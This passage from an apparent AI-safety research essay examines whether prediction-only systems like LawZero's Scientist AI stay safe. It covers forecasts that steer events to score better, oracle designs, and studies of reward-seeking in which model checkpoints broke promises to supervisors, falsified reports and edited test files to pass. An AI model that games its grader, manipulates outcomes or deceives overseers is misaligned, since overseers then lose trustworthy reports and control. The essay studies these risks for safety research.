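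This is a good answer to the claim that a passive predictor must be cut off from new information. It also allows most of the internal choices on Gwern's list. It is less informative about the safety of the resulting system, because the paper's theorem does not cover agentic scaffolds. Bengio and colleagues add that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would fall outside the setting they analysed and bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

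LawZero has shown that developers can write the goal of a system that acts in readable code, but a readable goal can still be a bad one. An auditor would probably approve a program that chooses the action most likely to result in "no reports of flooding", without realizing that the program could achieve this by cutting the town's telephone lines. The guardrail should block that action, but only if its definition of harm covers cutting the lines and the Predictor estimates the harm correctly.

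Searching through many actions also makes the Predictor's errors more important. Suppose 1,000 candidate actions each have a true success probability of 0.50, and the Predictor's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.66, so a program that picks the top-rated action will overestimate its chance of success by about 0.16. A search among actions that pass the guardrail can likewise favour those whose harm the Predictor underestimates. The accuracy argument for Scientist AI concerns average performance over the questions that people ask, and questions about the action a planner finally chooses are far from average.

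Bengio told Wiblin that he was working on an agentic version of Scientist AI with the same kind of guarantees, using a modified form of training. The paper that followed in July does not include the agentic version.

### What the 2026 capability data show

Prediction is still improving, so the competition argument remains open. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which is the average log score of its models on text they have not seen. Pachocki argues that the many other techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

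The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. On this measure, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 37%, and the third model gave it about 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. *Pre-training is (still)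 not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time.

These measurements are useful here because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. They track a model that has only learned to predict recorded text. But predicting the next token of a program differs from estimating whether a statement is true, so the curves provide little evidence about how well Scientist AI would work.

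Companies also usually train the raw predictor further and deploy it as an agent, rather than selling it as it is. Researchers often treat prediction as a step towards agents too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), for example, studies world models as parts for building them.

Some data suggest that the later stages of training contribute a lot. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on a general capabilities index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%), so roughly half the progress came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

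Not all of that half comes from agency. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months, around the time capabilities began improving faster. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions. The result fits the idea that the training mainly improved agents' use of tools, but it comes from one test and has several possible explanations.

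### A comparison that would decide the matter

A raw predictor and a finished agent differ both in what they were trained on and in whether they can act, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of the two. A better experiment would start from one pretrained model and give every version the same additional computing power.

| | Answers questions only | Runs in a scaffold that can search and act |
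|---|---|---|
| Further training on recorded outcomes only | Passive predictor | Predictor in a scaffold |
| Further training on the results of its own actions | Trained agent, limited to answering | Trained agent with full use of tools |

The tests should include forecasts, long practical tasks and scientific problems that no recorded experiment can settle. They should also measure how much human review is needed and record any attempts to exceed permissions.

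If the two versions in the scaffold performed about equally well, developers could have a useful agent without training it on the consequences of its actions. The competition argument would then be much weaker, although Raymond D would still be right that the useful system acts. If the trained agent did much better, the gap would show how much performance LawZero's design gives up. The left-hand column would test Gwern's stronger claim that learning to act improves prediction. If it does, an agent limited to answering questions should still make better forecasts than the passive predictor.

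None of the 2026 analyses makes this comparison. The household-game experiment with a separate prediction stage came closer, but it eventually trained both of its networks to act. It therefore showed that learning to predict helps an agent, without settling how capable a predictor could become before it became an agent itself.

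## Does scoring accuracy reward changing the world?

A predictor can affect events without a planner or a scaffold, because people act on its forecasts. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the estimate is below 0.5, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.10. If the estimate is 0.5 or higher, most depositors rush to withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 0.95.

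| Published risk | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.20 |

Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.95 are both correct once published. The expected Brier loss of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the first and 0.0475 for the second. A system that minimised its expected loss, taking its own influence into account, would therefore publish 0.95 and start the panic. Even an incorrect forecast of 0.80 has a lower expected loss than the correct forecast of 0.10.

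The score favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, whether it is good or bad. If a panic brought the bank down only 80% of the time, a correct forecast of panic would have an average loss of 0.16, and the score would favour calm. Hudson notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that strictly proper scoring rules give better expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme. In Hudson's worst case, the score could favour a person's death because a dead person is easier to predict than a living one.

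This is a problem of outer alignment, because a system that met its training objective perfectly would cause the bank run.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "performative" for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, inflation forecasts can change what people buy, and crime forecasts can change where the police patrol.

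Let f(p) be the chance of the event after someone publishes the forecast p. A forecast is a *fixed point* when f(p) = p. The bank example has two fixed points, 0.10 and 0.95. Perdomo and colleagues call a fixed point *performatively stable*, because it is calibrated against the outcomes that follow when people act on it. A *performatively optimal* prediction has the best expected score when its effect on the outcome is included, and it need not be a fixed point.

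*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) counts a prediction as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the forecaster still believes it after publishing it. By this standard, predictions of 0.95 and 0.10 are equally honest, so honesty alone does not protect the bank.

### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

Most work on proper scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), which cites an explicit statement of this assumption from as early as 1956.

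Oesterheld and colleagues proved that without the assumption, every strictly proper rule fails in some cases, even when there is only one fixed point. Suppose raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the bank's real chance of failure by only 2 points, and 0.30 is the only forecast that matches the real chance it produces. Publishing 0.30 gives an expected Brier loss of 0.210. Publishing 0.233 lowers the real chance to 0.287 and the loss to 0.207. That is the best-scoring forecast, yet it understates the risk by about 5 points. It scores better because moving the real chance away from 0.5 makes the outcome slightly easier to predict.

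They also proved that if the response f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is exactly 0 or 1. In their bank-run example, the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points, so each one, if published, matches the resulting probability of a run. Publishing 0.9 gives an expected Brier loss of 0.09. But by their formula, publishing 1 makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an expected loss of 0.054, so a forecaster scores better by announcing that a run is certain.

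For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, the error is the gap between the best-scoring forecast p and the real chance, and it is at most s × |p − 0.5|. Here s is the fastest rate at which the forecast shifts that chance. In the example with one fixed point, s is 0.2 and the error equals the limit of 0.053. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain from dishonesty.

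For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show how developers who know a limit on the forecaster's influence can build a proper scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close as they like to the real chance. However, such a rule penalizes mistakes very unevenly. With a maximum influence of 0.5 and an allowed error of 0.01, their formula penalizes a small mistake near 2/3 about 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. A model trained with such a rule might learn very little about events whose chances are close to even.

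Even this rule always favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, depending on how the developers set it up. They could choose the version that favours the calm forecast for the bank, but they would have to know in advance which outcome was good, and they would be building a preference about the world into the score.

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the Brier score. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, and errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but it covers only yes-or-no questions, and its model includes audits and assumes particular forms of influence.

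### Hiding the answer

Another approach is to keep the standard scoring rule but prevent the forecast from influencing the outcome used to score it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer. As a worst case, the paper assumed that the oracle was a superintelligent system that would escape if escaping earned it a reward.

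The oracle answers each question, and then a random draw decides whether anyone will read the answer. Usually, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Occasionally, an *erasure* hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is I × S, where S is a proper score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

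If the bank fails with probability 0.20 when the newspaper prints no forecast, the oracle gets the highest expected reward by answering 0.20. It gains nothing from starting a panic, because no depositor has seen the forecasts that count towards its reward.

The drawback is that the published answer predicts what would happen if it were not published. When the newspaper prints 0.20, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.10. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same effect in a small experiment with an oracle, a neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learned to predict 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The oracle's error fell to zero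 on hidden answers but not on published ones.

This kind of error can be useful in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. But the design removes only the incentive to do harm, so a truthful answer can still cause it. If rumours had already raised the bank's risk to 0.60, the oracle would truthfully answer 0.60, and the newspaper would start the run by printing that figure.

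Erasures also have practical drawbacks. If they occur for 1% of questions, 10,000 questions yield only 100 scores, and in those 100 cases people go without an answer they may have needed. The operators can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second's answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, then after an erasure somebody still has to test the treatment to score a prediction that nobody has read. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by having them occur only in the model world that the system uses for planning. The answer then depends on how well that model describes a world without the prediction.

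### Restricting the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. An oracle limited to "yes" and "no" would have difficulty persuading anyone to release it. The oracle must also receive its whole reward for one answer before it gets the next question. Otherwise, it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers.

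The restriction does not solve the problem in the bank example. If the oracle may say only "safe" or "will fail", the first answer comes true 90% of the time and the second 95% of the time, so rewarding accuracy still favours the answer that causes the panic. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognised this limit, writing that the design works worst on questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. It suits questions where the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything.

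Within that limit, the oracle can handle some questions that are hard to score. For example, operators who want to find the most promising research project on a list could fund both the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle based on how much better its choice did.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

A forecast affects the outcome through what people do in response. If a forecaster predicts the outcome under each possible response, the forecast doesn't have to account for its own effect. A regulator deciding whether to give a bank an emergency loan could ask for the bank's chance of surviving with the loan and its chance without it.

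This creates a different incentive to lie. Suppose the bank would survive with probability 0.5 if it got the loan and 0.25 if it did not. An honest forecaster leads the regulator to lend and has an expected log loss of 0.69. A forecaster who falsely gives the loan a 0.2 chance of success leads the regulator to refuse it, which makes the outcome more predictable and lowers the expected loss to 0.56. The false forecast is never scored, because nobody sees what would have happened with the loan. These probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single forecaster if the regulator always takes the action with the best forecast.

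Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much it beats the average of the others. If the regulator's choice makes the outcome easier to predict, every forecaster benefits equally and the gains cancel out.

Suppose one forecaster gives the loan its true 0.5 chance and the other falsely says 0.2. The regulator uses the more hopeful forecast for each action, so it lends. The liar's expected Brier loss is 0.34, which is 0.09 worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25. If the liar instead overstates the bank's chances without a loan as 0.6, the regulator refuses the loan and the honest forecaster wins by about 0.12. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the regulator takes the best action and gets honest forecasts about it. Any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike and has this property must also be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to choose one by accident.

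Competition alone would not fix the problem with the newspaper's original question. If one forecaster says 0.10 and its rival publishes 0.95, the bank probably fails, and the rival wins by 0.72 on average. The method works only when both have forecast what would happen under the action that is taken.

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without it learned to steer the decision towards predictable outcomes. They became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Models trained to compete did not learn to steer, and competitive training also removed much of the steering from models that had already learned it.

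The theory assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, although the experiments suggest the method can tolerate some disagreement. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant to choose but not which dish, leaving the forecaster free to influence the order. The problem is harder in the bank example. The regulator can list its own options, but if the forecasts are public, thousands of depositors will also react to them, and the list doesn't include their reactions.

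A prediction market also weakens the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little effect on the price, the price settles near a fixed point. No trader can profit much by moving the outcome, though the market may still settle on the panic.

### Letting the scaffold choose

Scientist AI leaves the connection between forecast and outcome in place and makes it part of the question. For each candidate number q, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely the bank would be to fail if the system released q. It looks for a number that satisfies

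q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where y is the bank's failure, x is the context, and "do" means that someone sets the published number by hand. Bengio and colleagues call this the performative prediction consistency constraint. In the bank example, an accurate Predictor would answer 0.10 for every candidate below 0.5 and 0.95 for the rest, so only 0.10 and 0.95 satisfy it.

The scaffold then chooses between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the number with the lower predicted risk of harm, which selects 0.10. The guardrail gives the same result if the harmful event is the bank's failure. The chance of failure is 0.20 when the system abstains. Relative to that baseline, releasing 0.95 raises the log-odds of failure by about 4.3, while releasing 0.10 lowers them.

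Readers therefore get a forecast that is true after publication, which the counterfactual oracle does not provide. The system still determines whether there will be a bank run, but it does so through readable code rather than a preference hidden in a network.

Some questions have no fixed point. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits as soon as the published risk reaches 0.5, and that the bank fails with probability 0.10 with the guarantee and 0.95 without it. Every published forecast is then wrong. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold publish the number with roughly the smallest gap between forecast and real risk. Here that number is 0.5, and the real risk would be 0.10. A fixed point always exists if the real chance changes smoothly with the forecast, but the chance can jump when a government guarantee or other decision depends on a threshold.

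A more serious difficulty is that the Predictor must predict how people will react to its forecasts, and its training data may contain little relevant evidence. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a prediction affects the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how much these situations would teach a model about frightened depositors. If the Predictor wrongly expects a forecast of 0.10 to reassure them, the scaffold will publish a falsely reassuring forecast, and the rule for choosing among fixed points will not detect the error.

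### Recorded and live outcomes

All of these remedies are for forecasts whose outcomes are still open. Once an outcome has been recorded, a forecast can't change it, so the response f is flat and the ordinary guarantee for proper scoring rules applies in full. Training on recorded outcomes is therefore the simplest way to avoid rewarding influence, and it needs no erasures or rival forecasters.

With live outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the incentive depends on the training algorithm. Ordinary gradient training treats the observed outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. If a model starts at 0.20 and the bank fails 10% of the time, training lowers its forecast to 0.10. If it starts at 0.60, training raises its forecast to 0.95. In neither case is the model rewarded for choosing the more predictable outcome. Reinforcement learning with policy gradients, however, reinforces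 any forecast that scored well, even if it scored well because it influenced the outcome. If a model publishes 0.10 for some banks and 0.95 for others, training pushes it towards 0.95, because the average loss is 0.0475 there and 0.09 at 0.10.

This matters for *FutureWorld*, which combines reinforcement learning with live outcomes. But its models make four attempts at each question, and all four are scored against the same outcome. This changes the incentive if training compares the attempts with each other, as GRPO does.

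Suppose three attempts give a forecast of 0.10 and one gives 0.95, and the developers publish one of the four at random. If they publish the 0.95, the event probably happens, and the 0.95 has an expected loss 0.54 better than the group's average. But they are three times as likely to publish a 0.10, and then the 0.95 does worse than average by the same amount, so on average training pushes the model away from 0.95. If three attempts gave 0.95 and one gave 0.10, training would push the model away from 0.10 just as strongly. The comparison therefore favours the forecast the model already makes most often and gives no extra reward for panic.

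That protection applies only to comparisons on the same outcome. If developers tried two checkpoints in different countries and kept the one with the better live score, they would keep the one that caused panics. Newspapers that bought forecasts from the company with the best record would create the same pressure. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways a system could come to exploit its influence without anyone designing it to. Another is that a model trained only on historical data could behave differently once its forecasts can affect events.

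The experiment in *FutureWorld* is too small to give a model much opportunity to influence the outcomes it forecasts. The risk would grow if a company trained a model on live political or financial questions while selling the same forecasts to people who could affect the outcomes.

### Retraining on the results

Under Scientist AI's rules, developers can add later outcomes only to the dataset for the next training run. Each run therefore trains on a fixed dataset, although earlier forecasts have influenced its contents.

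Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a fixed point with nearly the lowest possible loss. In the example where 0.30 is the only fixed point, a first model that forecasts 0.50 leads to a failure rate of 0.34. A second model trained on those results forecasts 0.34, which leads to a rate of 0.308, and the third model's forecast leads to about 0.302. The sequence approaches 0.30, the forecast that matches the failure rate it leads to, rather than 0.233, which scores better. Retraining therefore does not reward influence the way reinforcement learning can.

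Retraining on past outcomes can still preserve a bad outcome. If the first model learned from a year of crisis and forecasts a 0.60 chance that a bank will fail, depositors panic, the next dataset shows a failure rate of 0.95, and every later dataset shows a similar rate. The scoring never rewarded the panic, but the records contain no case in which a low forecast kept depositors calm. A Predictor that models its forecasts as interventions could in principle work out that they are causing the runs. To do that reliably, it would need records of what happened after different forecasts, or good evidence about depositors from elsewhere.

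Choosing between designs may also bring back the incentive to change the world between runs. Suppose a company has two designs and has released forecasts only from the first. The new dataset contains outcomes that those forecasts helped cause, so a new model of the first design may fit the data better than one of the second. Bengio and colleagues let developers choose checkpoints by their performance on fixed data, and choosing between designs this way seems to satisfy that rule as written. But over many rounds, it could favour designs whose forecasts make the world easier for them to predict.

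Checking forecasts against outcomes might not reveal the problem. A newspaper that printed 0.95 for every bank, for example, would have an excellent calibration record. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

### Experiments so far

A limited search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 on whether trained forecasters learn to exploit their influence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists the effect of an oracle's advice on outcomes among the fundamental problems with oracles, but as a theoretical concern. Hudson's experiment is the closest to a test, but only a partial one, because the training calculation deliberately included the forecast's effect on the decision. It shows that a model can learn to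 steer when training rewards it for doing so, but not how often ordinary live training would have the same result.

The evidence is better that people respond to forecasts in a way a model could exploit. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game based on Newcomb's paradox, in which a player takes one box or two and an AI predicts the choice. The AI always predicted one box for some participants and two for the others. Participants did not know this, but they saw after each round whether the prediction had been right. They adapted their choices to the predictions, which made an arbitrary forecast come true more often. Repeated use could therefore make an AI look more capable even if the system had not improved.

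The AI in that study never learned from the results. Researchers could replace it with a forecaster trained by reinforcement learning on the participants' choices, and train a second copy whose predictions nobody sees. If people followed one prediction more reliably than the other, a model that exploited its influence should make that prediction more and more often, while the hidden copy should not.

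## Do predictors acquire goals from their data or their training?

A training signal that ignores how predictions influence the world doesn't determine what the trained network will do. The network learns from text written by people with goals, and it may acquire those goals. Reinforcement learning may train it to work out what its grader will reward. It could also model the world accurately but still answer as a person would, including the mistakes a person would make.

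### Goals in the text

A model needs some grasp of scheming to predict a scheming character's next line. Bengio and colleagues think language models may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation in this way, without anyone intending it. On the simulator view, such a drive belongs to the character and goes away when the prompt changes. A model with its own goal should pursue it under many unrelated prompts.

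The studies that Bengio and colleagues cite in support describe models that deceived people, resisted shutdown or behaved differently when they detected a test. Most of those models were finished assistants, which developers had trained further on human approval and success at tasks, so either imitation or reward could explain the behaviour.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) separates the effects of data and training on a very small scale. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games played by a Bayesian player. Habit and evidence can conflict in these games, because a familiar action usually works but the clues may favour switching to another. The researchers could calculate exactly how strong the habit and the evidence were, and which decision was best.

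After training on prediction alone, the models hedged much as the recorded player did. Suppose, for illustration, that the player switches in 80% of games that reach a certain position, and that switching is right 80% of the time. The model gets the best log score by giving switching a probability of 0.8. If it then picks its own moves by sampling from its predictions, it chooses correctly in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of games, whereas a model with the goal of winning would always switch and choose correctly in 80%.

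Reinforcement learning (RL) on the results made the models switch more often where switching helped and less often where it did not. This training worked only if a model already tried the right action sometimes, because a reward cannot reinforce an action that the model never takes. The amount of training needed depended on the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model.

Data and training may therefore work together to produce goals. A model can learn many behaviors from human writing, including manipulation, and RL can later reinforce some of them. This is a reason to worry about applying RL to a pretrained language model, even if prediction alone produces no goals. However, the study tested small models on puzzles, which is weak evidence about large models trained on human writing, and it did not look for goals that persist across unrelated prompts.

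### Marking the source of a claim

Contextualization is meant to weaken imitation by recording who said what. *Synthetic document finetuning*, a method of planting beliefs in a model, provides some indirect evidence on whether such labels matter. A language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers then train another model on them with ordinary next-word prediction.

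*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Slocum and colleagues, who found that models treat planted claims much like real knowledge, applying them to loosely related tasks and standing by them under hostile questioning. Ordinary training to predict a consistent set of false documents can therefore give a model something that functions as a belief. Contextualization is supposed to solve this problem.

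Slocum and colleagues put a tag at the start of every planted document and mixed in ordinary text, to stop the model from bringing up the planted facts in unrelated conversations. The tag becomes a trigger for the facts, so the model is less likely to use them when the tag is absent. Højmark and colleagues wanted their models to use the facts, so they used neither the tag nor the ordinary text.

A tag in the training data can therefore change when a model uses a claim, but it is less clear that the tag changes whether the model treats the claim as true. The tag carried no information about any source's reliability, and a model might still store the claim as true but fail to retrieve it without the tag.

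The planted documents also suggest a way to defeat contextualization. They include a company style guide, a staff meeting transcript, and a training manual on an invented EU law about the layout of computer code. About 4,600 documents supported each fictional world. If a pipeline attributed every document to its apparent source, thousands of independent sources would seem to agree. Even a careful Bayesian reasoner would believe them unless it worked out that one program had written all the documents.

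### Learning what the grader wants

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes two behaviours that people often confuse. *Reward-hacking* means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the conclusion. A game-playing program that spun its boat in circles was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

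That model behaves exactly as its developers want. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell a reward-seeker from a well-intentioned model by watching what it does. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, therefore change what a model believes about its grader and look for a change in behaviour:

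1. They train one copy of a model on documents that describe a grader who rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) and users who prefer explicit loops.
2. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They give both copies ordinary coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

If the copy whose grader likes comprehensions uses them more, the grader's preference has outweighed the users'. The documents describe what each party rewards but never show an AI responding to it, so the model has no example to imitate. The researchers use documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise that it is being tested.

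Early experiments planted one preference at a time, and this failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and so it adopted comprehensions. Planting two opposed preferences blocks that inference.

The measure is a difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other party does not) − logit R(other party wants f, grader does not)

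Here R is the share of programs with feature f, and logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)). To check the method, the researchers applied it to three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. It mostly identified the right party. In three of four tests, though, the version trained to please users scored as slightly favoring the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

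They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more, on average across 14 coding tests. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The checkpoints' choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little.

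Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. Half the planted documents described what the grader rewards, and the other half stated that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
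|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before anyone planted a belief. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it honest, so its good behaviour in that condition seems to depend on the grader. A second task, which tempts the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

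Training on cheating has a related effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it learned to pass by editing the test files. That model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The same kind of training raised the average shift from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

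Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of an increase during RL comes from a single run of one model family, and that they relied mostly on short programming tasks. They also cite Anthropic's report that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of its Claude Fable 5. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result would be hard to interpret, since they had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. Olmo's training may have avoided the problem, or the documents may have failed to instill the planted beliefs. Either way, it is too early to conclude that RL automatically produces reward-seeking.

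### Why varied training might favour it

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

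Suppose developers can run 10,000 updates. With 10 environments, the skill specific to each one gets 1,000 updates, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so it can gain from all 10,000 updates in both cases. *Physics of RL*, a post about a simpler toy model, finds that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, if the training is varied enough. The boundary is roughly a power law, so making the habit rarer at the start raises the variety needed by a predictable factor.

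The argument that varied training should favour reward-seeking also applies to arithmetic and careful reading, which help on nearly every task too. Which general habit training strengthens most depends on how much reward each one adds, and thinking about the grader adds extra reward only where the grader's verdict differs from the truth about the task.

### Forecasters rewarded for accuracy

If the labels are always right, predicting the grader's verdict is the same task as predicting the event, so modeling the grader does not improve a forecaster's score. This is the best reason to expect less reward-seeking from training on recorded outcomes than from training on coding tasks, where a program can pass its tests without working.

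Labels are sometimes wrong, however. Suppose an event has a 0.30 chance of happening, newspapers report it 80% of the time when it does, and the labelling program counts an unreported event as not having happened. The label is then "yes" with probability 0.24. The expected Brier loss is 0.182 for answering 0.24 and 0.186 for the honest answer of 0.30. The difference is tiny, but it favors the lower answer on every such question.

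Any method that trains on those labels pushes the forecast towards 0.24, even if the model has no concept of a grader. If the developers later fixed the labels, a model that had only learned the habit would keep reporting 0.24, while a reward-seeker that knew about the fix would move to 0.30. The reward-seeker would also be more likely to notice when its forecasts could raise its score by influencing a live outcome.

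Like the o3 run, *Future-as-Label* and *FutureWorld* start from language models trained on text about graders, use RL, and cover many subjects in their questions, although every question has the same kind of reward. Højmark and colleagues tested no forecasters, but their method would be easy to apply to them. One copy of a forecaster would learn that the labelling program counts unreported events as "no", and another that it counts doubtful cases as "yes". Both would then estimate how likely certain events are, with no mention of scoring. If the forecaster is honest, the two copies should give the same answers.

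The o3 findings apply less to Scientist AI's Predictor, which starts from a random network and receives no reward for the effects of its answers. But it must fit the records, which leads to a different problem.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thief who steals a diamond from a vault and hides the theft by placing a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. A model that predicts the camera's images may well represent the theft internally, since the screen affects later frames, but a guard watching the video sees a diamond. The problem of how to train the model to report to people what it represents is usually called ELK, after the paper's title.

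The natural approach is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in words. Developers train it on cases where people know the answer. But in those cases, a reporter that imitates what a person watching the video would say does as well as an honest one that translates what the predictor represents.

| Case | Camera shows | Honest reporter | Imitator | Label from people |
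|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| Thief takes the diamond openly | Empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Thief hides the theft with a screen | Diamond | Gone | Present | Missing, or wrongly "present" |

If the developers leave hidden thefts out of the training data, the honest reporter and the imitator score equally well. If they include hidden thefts with the labels people would give, the imitator scores better. For example, if one case in a hundred is a hidden theft, the honest reporter matches 99% of the labels and the imitator matches all of them. More data of the same kind would not help. A predictor trained on human writing also already has a good model of people, which makes imitation easier to learn.

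Better checks help, up to a point. Someone can open the vault a day later and correct the label, so that the answer comes from observing the world, and a scale under the stand would catch some thefts at once. But a reporter could then learn to predict what the best available check will show, and thefts that no check exposes would still have wrong labels.

This matters little for many forecasting questions, because elections and mergers leave a public record. It matters much more for a guardrail, which has to estimate the chance of harms that someone may have hidden or that nobody notices. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes how a planner makes the problem worse. The planner searches for actions whose predicted camera images look good, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. If one plan in a million tampers with the cameras, a planner that examines ten million will find about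 ten such plans, and their predicted images may look better than those of any plan that leaves the cameras alone.

### LawZero's partial answer

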